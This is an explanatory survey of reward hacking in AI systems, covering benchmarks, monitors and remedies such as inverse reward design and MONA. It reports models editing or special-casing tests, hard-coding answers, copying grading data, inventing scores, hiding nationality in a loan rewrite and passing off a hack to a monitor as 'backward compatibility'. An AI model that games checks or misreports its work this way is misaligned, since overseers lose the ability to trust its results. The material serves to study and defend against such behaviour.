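Programmers can apply the do-nothing check to their tests by running them on the unchanged code. If a test for a repair already passes on that code, it isn't testing the repair. A vacuity check finds a similar fault in a formula.

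Designers can also remove one suspicious ability, such as the vacuum's dump action, and see how far the score falls. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI found models searching the web for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked the models' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of these benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

### Tests that expose shortcuts

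A passing score on an ordinary task could come from honest work or from cheating, but an agent can pass *ImpossibleBench* only by breaking its instructions. *ImpossibleBench* uses Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. A *one-off* change replaces one correct answer with a wrong one, such as requiring a function to return 3 when it should return 2. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the program would have to give two different answers to the same question. *ImpossibleBench* instructs agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

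To check that the tasks from SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the researchers ran the altered tests on the unchanged code and on the known correct repair. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either the unchanged code or the repair passed. That left 349 tasks, each in both versions. They also used 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, but had no standard solutions to check those against.

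GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others counted how many times a test called their function and changed the answer on the second call, or returned an object that compared as equal to any text.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate ranged from 92% with loose wording to 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers let the agent end the task by flagging it for a human, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Designers can also use these flags to find tests that contradict the task.

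Gabor and colleagues object that many of these supposed cheats correct a faulty test, which is arguably what a user would want. This objection matters more for judging the model's character than for judging the benchmark. NIST argues that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not on what the model meant or understood.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant shortcuts in their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena. The benchmark gives a model a text game such as Wordle and a mock file system to explore. Depending on the game, the file system may contain the solution, game code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents the opponent will see on every turn. Software records when a model uses one of these shortcuts, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour.

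The study covered 12 models and 21 games, with three games per session. Averaged over the four types of shortcut, the models took one in 17.2% of sessions, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model took one type of shortcut was a poor predictor of how often it took another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sessions. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of sessions and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. In separate experiments with five of these or similar models, harder puzzles generally led to more shortcuts, and explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced but did not eliminate them.

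Automatic detection can only record shortcuts that the designers thought of. It also counts any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model was just looking around. A capable model may also infer that a solution file in an unusual place was planted as a test, and could then behave better than it would elsewhere.

*EvilGenie* is closer to ordinary work, because most of its problems can be solved honestly. On 145 clearly stated problems, Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code in 2.1%, while Gemini CLI altered the testing program in 0.7%. The other nine problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. When several agents cheat on the same problem, designers should check whether its tests are wrong.

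### Language models as judges

In *EvilGenie*, the best detector was another language model that read the problem and the submitted program. On the clearly stated problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm among the Codex and Claude submissions and missed no known hack. Adding hidden tests barely improved on this. But the 308 Codex and Claude submissions contained only 12 hacks, and by the paper's breakdown four or five of those were on clear problems. The researchers also reviewed mainly the submissions that a model judge or another automatic check had flagged, so they could have overlooked a hack that none of these checks caught.

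Longer tasks are harder to judge. *ImpossibleBench* used Claude models as monitors, and they caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. In one case, an agent had to stop a program from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting. The agent satisfied the test and described the result as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

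Judges also rely on what agents write about their own work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results for judges allowed a false alarm on 5% of honest runs. The judges caught 82% of hacks when they could see the agent's reasoning and the instruction to cheat. They caught 62% without that instruction and with explicit mentions of hacking edited out, and 44% with the reasoning blanked out. The drop from 62% to 44% is a fairer estimate of what the reasoning contributes than the drop from 82% to 44%.

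Even the 62% judge would be hard to use alone. If agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, it will flag 62 of those runs and 495 honest ones, so about eight in nine of its flags will be false. That is a good reason to have people check the flagged runs, as Gabor and colleagues did.

NIST found that its reviewer models identified shortcuts more reliably when it gave them the intended solution. NIST also averages the confidence of several reviewers, which reduces random errors but not a bias that all the reviewers share. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language model judges, calls random errors a problem of reliability and shared bias a problem of validity.

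A monitor can read a model's internal activity instead of depending on written explanations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared such a monitor on a model that rarely hacked, using examples of hacking written by a different model. After further training had made the first model hack often, the unchanged monitor flagged every hacked answer in a set of 553, with 14 false alarms. This is a strong result for a kind of hack the researchers had anticipated, but the experiment didn't test whether the monitor would notice an exploit nobody had imagined.

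### Reading what optimisation finds

Ordinary training stores what a model learns in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimise the model's written instructions instead. One language model attempts a batch of tasks. A second is given the attempts and their rewards, and rewrites the instructions to increase the reward. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. Any exploit the search finds is likely to appear in the instructions in plain English.

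They tried this with three flawed rewards:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward on those questions went to the hinted answer.
- Users asked about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI too much, and sensible answers for sceptical users.
- The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so a model could score higher by leaving it out.

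In one version of the first task, the hint was a black square beside a wrong answer. The best instructions told the model to choose the marked option and added, "This rule overrides all facts, logic, and Question text." The model chose the marked option every time. It scored 0.89 on the flawed reward but 0.39 on the true one, which counted only correct answers. Since it got all the hinted questions wrong, it must have answered about 78% of the others correctly.

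Biddulph and Carroll compared these instructions with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. In all three settings, when a model hacked often, a judge was more likely to find the exploit described in the optimised instructions than in a trained model's reasoning. The judges they used to detect and confirm hacking agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

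Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The flawed reward fell, the true reward rose, and the model under test hacked less. In a deployed system, a person could do the same editing. The deletion was easier than it might be in practice because the researchers told the editing model which exploit to look for.

Designers could also use the method to check a reward before training on it, by optimising a prompt, reading it, and fixing the reward. This takes fewer attempts than training, as reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many to reach its final reward. In two of the three settings, though, no prompt fully matched the reward that training achieved, so training may find exploits that a prompt search misses. If designers already have a trained model, they can show its answers to the model that rewrites the prompt, which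 helped it find better strategies in some settings.

The comparison with written reasoning favoured the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning about them. In most of the experiments, they also asked the rewriting model to look for exploits, though the prompts still seemed easier to monitor without that request. They used only one model to carry out the tasks. Optimised instructions also may not mention a bad habit the model already has. If a vacuum dumped its dirt from the start, the search would not need to add "dump the dirt" to its instructions.

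## How designers can close the gap

The most direct remedy is a better measure, such as dirt-steps for the vacuum, a potential-based bonus for a learner that goes in circles, or illness instead of cost for the health care software. When designers can't find a better measure, or don't know what is wrong with the one they have, they can describe the task more fully or take away the means of cheating. They can also build a machine that treats its objective as evidence of what they want, or limit how hard it optimises.

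### Saying what was left unsaid

In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong chess program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). The prompt described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" in which only a win would score. Astra could access the chess engine Stockfish and used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final report.

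Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition: the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't mention engines or tools. In each of five attempts, Astra opened the definition first, didn't use the engine, and lost.

Much shorter changes also worked. Hoang tried 41 wordings in three games each, then retested the five most promising in ten new games each. The retest was sensible because a wording could come top after only three games by luck, especially with 41 being tried. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", Astra used the engine in one of the ten games. It used the engine in none with a linked definition that read only "Own reasoning." and in three with one that read "Your own knowledge."

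Hoang argues that the first result may reflect an ambiguous instruction rather than cheating. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so the model could plausibly count the tools around it as part of its ability. In that case, it would have failed to guess an unstated rule, which is different from knowingly breaking one. But Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

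The results fit this argument quite well. Astra gave up almost certain wins once the wording discouraged using the engine, which a model trying to win by any means would not have done. But a model trying to predict what the grader rewards might have done the same, since the definition made that clear.

A small pilot from September 2026, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, added a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that never mentioned engines. Astra used the engine in three of ten games without the agreement and in none of ten with it. If that difference is real, Astra could already recognize that using the engine conflicted with honesty, and the original task was less ambiguous to it than Hoang suggests. However, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the agreement had no effect.

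A clearer instruction is an easy fix for someone who only wants the job done properly, whichever explanation is right. It lowered Astra's score from 19 wins in 20 games to almost none, but the lower score better measures how well the model plays chess.

The main objection is that designers have to know what they left out. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang's post, compares such a model to a genie that grants only wishes phrased with extreme precision. Hoang could try 41 phrasings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an AI system for practical work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. The vacuum's owner can add "and don't put the dirt back" only after realizing that the vacuum might dump out the dirt it collected.

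### Removing the loophole

Designers can also make the shortcut impossible, for example by removing the vacuum's dump action. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how much this helps with software agents. It gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain ID numbers, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead found the answers in a file of grading data and copied them in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, worked out that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

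The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. The two models have the same architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits far more often in all four families of tasks, which suggests that reinforcement learning encourages them. But all their later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

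The lowest rates are less exact than they look. According to the paper, no model had more than 95 scored runs in any one family, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%. Yet the paper lists 0.4% for V3 in one family. This discrepancy doesn't overturn the result, because the gap between the two DeepSeek models is much too large.

The benchmark then tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together, and averaged the results over all the models.

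| Change to the environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names, or add codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Check the work at each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Protect the grader and reject malformed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each change had removed the same share of exploits whether or not the others were in place, all four together would have left 1.3%. They left less than that, so they seem to block mostly different shortcuts.

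Hardening barely changed the success rate, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Many agents that had taken a shortcut could evidently do the work without it. Another part of the explanation is that the benchmark's grader recomputed the results on hidden data. Runs with invented scores had therefore already failed, so preventing agents from inventing scores couldn't lower the success rate.

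Hardening has drawbacks outside a benchmark. A vacuum that can't open its container can't empty it into a bin, and a coding agent that can't edit tests can't fix a faulty one. Designers also have much less control over a customer's house or computer than over a test environment.

As with instructions, the more basic objection is that designers can only remove shortcuts they have found. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* predicts diminishing returns from removing them as models discover subtler ones. Models also take the remaining shortcuts more often on harder tasks, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0% to 1.8%.

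### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of where the designer expected to use it. For example, a designer who awards a point for each unit of dirt a robot collects usually has a particular room in mind. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they tested.

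In their model, a reward is a list of weights, one for each feature of the robot's behaviour. The features might be the number of units collected and the number of dumps. Write w̃ for the weights the designer stated and w for a guess at the weights the designer really has in mind. The probability of that guess is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·c) / Z(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave the guess before it received any reward. The list c contains the average feature totals that result from optimising w̃ in the test environment, so w·c is how good that behaviour would be if the guess were right. The number β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and at β = 0 the designer chooses at random. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have stated. Dividing by it stops a guess from gaining credit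 merely because it rates all behaviour highly.

Suppose the designer tests the vacuum in the small room with 10 units of dirt, before it has a dump action. The stated reward is 1 point per unit collected and 0 points for dumping. The vacuum assigns equal probability to two guesses about the intended reward. In both, each unit collected earns 1 point, but dumping has no penalty in the first and loses 15 points in the second.

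In the test room, the robot collects 10 units and never dumps, so its behaviour is worth 10 points under either guess. No other reward could have made the robot dump there, so Z(w) is also the same for both guesses and the odds stay even. The fact that the designer didn't mention dumping is not evidence that dumping is acceptable, because the test could not have revealed the problem.

The robot can now dump what it has collected, and it has 100 steps. Uncertainty about whether dumping is penalised isn't enough to stop it from repeatedly dumping and cleaning. If the robot dumps eight times and collects 90 units, it scores 90 when dumping carries no penalty and −30 when it does. The average is 30, compared with 10 for cleaning once, so a robot that maximises its average score will dump.

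Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with caution. Their robot judges each plan by the lowest score that plan could get under any of the likely rewards. Eight dumps then score −30, a single dump scores at most 5, and cleaning once scores 10, so the robot cleans the room once and stops.

The conclusion changes if the designer ran the test with a working dump action. The stated reward would then have produced nine dumps, and a designer who objected to them could have stated the reward with the 15-point fine instead. If those were the only two rewards available and β is 0.1, the robot becomes more than 99% sure that dumping carries no fine. That is reasonable if the designer watched the test, but if the designer read only the final score, the robot has mistaken a careless check for permission to dump.

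The experiments used a grid called Lavaland. A simulated designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, on maps without lava. The robot then moves to maps where 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava. One that uses inverse reward design treats the value of lava as uncertain, because any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it goes round. This worked reliably when the robot had a separate sensor for each type of ground, but much less well when it had to use a classifier that the designer had trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

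A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Designers can also supply more evidence of what they want. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the system infers a single goal that would explain them all. A designer who had to write one reward for a vacuum with a dump action and another for a vacuum without one might well notice that the dump action calls for a different reward.

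### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from everything the person does, including instructions, corrections and ordinary choices. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell described such a game in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine in the game is a version of the uncertain agent that Russell and Norvig's textbook recommends.

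The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask the owner before acting. Compared with cleaning once, the plan with eight dumps gains 80 points if dumping is free and loses 40 if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely, going ahead gains 20 points on average. Suppose the robot asks first, and the owner allows the plan only if dumping is free. Half the time the robot gains 80 points, and half the time it cleans once and gains nothing, for an average of 40. That is 20 points more than going ahead, so the robot should ask unless the question would bother the owner by more than 20 points.

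The same reasoning applies to an off switch. If the owner reaches for it, the robot learns that its plan is probably bad, so letting itself be switched off scores higher on the owner's reward than continuing.

All of this depends on the robot's starting assumptions. If it begins certain that dumping does no harm, it expects to gain 80 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to ask. Evidence can't correct that mistake, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. If the owner shouts on seeing the dirt, the robot has to attribute the shouting to something other than harm from the dumping.

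A robot can also misread its owner even when the right goal is among those it considers. If it assumes that people object at once to anything they dislike, it will take silence as approval, even when the owner is away at work.

Designers can reduce the risk by starting the robot with a wide range of possible goals. But they can't include a consideration that nobody has thought of, or one that the robot has no way to represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Lavaland described the ground only by its colour values, probably no set of weights would capture the true reward well. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to their work, also needs a prior over the possible true rewards. With these methods, designers write a list of objectives that has to contain the correct one, which is usually easier than writing the correct one directly, but they can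 still leave it out.

### Stopping early

Much of the damage from overoptimisation comes late in training, so designers can avoid it by stopping early. If they have a held-out measure, they can stop when it starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline without a second measure.

The stopping rule treats each reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and designers must know the largest possible angle between the stated reward and the true one. Suppose the stated reward points due north and the true one lies within 30° of north. Training moves the policy north until the limits of the environment push it more and more to the side. A step 50° east of north is safe, because it is at most 80° from the true direction and must increase the true reward. A step 65° east of north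 could be 95° from the true direction and reduce the true reward, so training stops before taking it.

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments and trained agents on rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward began to fall once optimisation passed some point. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real systems go wrong.

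The rule guards against the worst direction within the permitted angle, so it often stops training when more would still help. On average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Designers also rarely know the angle, and a team that had never thought of dumping would greatly underestimate the angle.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can instead let training continue but subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a policy they already trust. Developers routinely do this when they train chatbots on human feedback. They maximise the learned reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's answers and the original's.

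Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty is unsuitable for systems that act over many steps, because it compares the actions two policies choose in a given situation, and small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the trusted one even as the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

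They instead penalise the square root of χ², the quantity from their theorem on correlated proxies. It compares how the two policies divide their time among situations and actions, and it grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does things the trusted one rarely does.

The table gives the median true reward in the settings where training on the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

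| Setting | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid puzzle | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on situations and actions beat the base policy and the usual penalty in all four. For a language model that writes a single answer, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions, so the researchers could only compare the χ² and KL formulas. χ² scored 16.94, KL 16.81 and the base policy 16.37.

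How much improvement is lost with the penalty varies widely. In traffic control and insulin dosing, training with the penalty achieved roughly 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. With pandemic restrictions, it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policies there are unlike the base policy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which designers normally can't see. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty.

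### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) presents the strongest mathematical objection to KL penalties. It treats the learned reward as the true benefit plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size increases. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and being no more useful.

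Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x points is 1/x³, so one answer in a billion gets more than 1,000 undeserved points. A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original. The errors in those answers average 1,500 points, so the average reward rises by 15. The KL divergence from the original is only about 0.15, because the policy is unchanged 99% of the time.

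A policy can reduce the penalty further by exploiting larger errors less often. If it gives answers with errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 answers, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to about 0.0024. As the errors become rarer and larger, the penalty can shrink towards zero while the gain stays the same. Almost all of the policy's answers are still no better than those of the model the designers started with.

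The trick fails when errors follow a normal distribution, because errors above 1,000 standard deviations are so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty works better in this example. The square root of χ² is about 316 for the policy that cheats 1% of the time and about 3,160 for the one that cheats once in 10,000 times, so rarer, larger errors get a bigger penalty. But if the chance of an error above x were 1/x^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the χ² penalty would also shrink towards zero as the errors grew.

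To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The scores one model gave to 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. They note that a more powerful search might find more extreme scores. The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist near the original policy, not that training would find them.

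Designers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this can create another gap between the measure and the benefit. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A KL penalty can fail even without heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true benefit, optimisation should keep improving the benefit. But Gao and colleagues saw the benefit fall in their experiments with language models, probably because the errors weren't independent, so the answers that fooled the reward model were also worse than average.

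### Short horizons with human approval

A vacuum that optimizes only its next reward won't dump its dirt, but it also has no incentive to take useful actions whose benefits come later, such as driving to a bin. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes adding an approval score to the immediate reward for each action. An overseer sets this score by estimating how useful the action will be later. Training increases the sum for that action alone and never passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

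An overseer would approve of the vacuum carrying its dirt to a bin. On a clean floor, dumping dirt and waiting both earn an immediate reward of zero, so slight disapproval of dumping is enough to prevent the loop of dumping dirt and collecting it again. The overseer doesn't need to work out that the vacuum could earn more reward this way.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

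- *Writing tests and code*: a language model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program that has to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
- *Loan decisions*: a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten version. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
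- *Pushing blocks*: an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both in. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended.

A monitor isn't always enough. In the loan example, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way avoided the penalty without being any fairer.

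MONA's protection depends on the overseer basing approval on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not on whether it turned out well. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and based the approval on the result. The model again learned to hide the nationality, because doing so helped the copy make profitable decisions.

The method also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. It could also try to win the overseer's approval with a misleading action. A single huge error in the immediate reward would attract a short-sighted agent as much as any other.

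The main drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A system trained this way would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and fix. They developed it for later systems whose plans people might not be able to follow.

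### Choosing between the remedies

A designer who has found a particular loophole should normally start by naming it or removing it, because that reduces performance the least. Cautious inference and limits on optimisation are more useful against loopholes that nobody has listed. These remedies can work together. For example, designers could build a robot that cannot open its container over the floor and that asks before doing anything they never tested.

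| Remedy | What designers need to know | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better measure | What the benefit looks like in the world | Known differences between score and benefit | Faults in the new measure, and tampering with it |
| Fuller instruction | Which behaviour they forgot to rule out | Misunderstandings | Deliberate cheating and unforeseen shortcuts |
| Removing the loophole | Where the shortcuts are | Those shortcuts, with little loss of success | Shortcuts nobody has found |
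| Inverse reward design | Where they tested the reward, and a prior that includes the true one | Harm in situations the test didn't cover | Careless testing, and good opportunities the robot avoids |
| Assistance game | A suitable prior, and how people reveal their goals | Mistakes that a question or correction would prevent | Confident false assumptions |
| Early stopping | How far the measure can diverge from the benefit | Decline late in training | Improvements that further training would have brought |
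| Penalty for departure | A policy they trust, and how strong to make the penalty | Drift into unfamiliar behaviour | Rare but enormous errors, and faults in the trusted policy |
| MONA | How to judge a step before seeing its result | Plans that set up a later cheat | Cheating in one step, and good plans the overseer can't follow |
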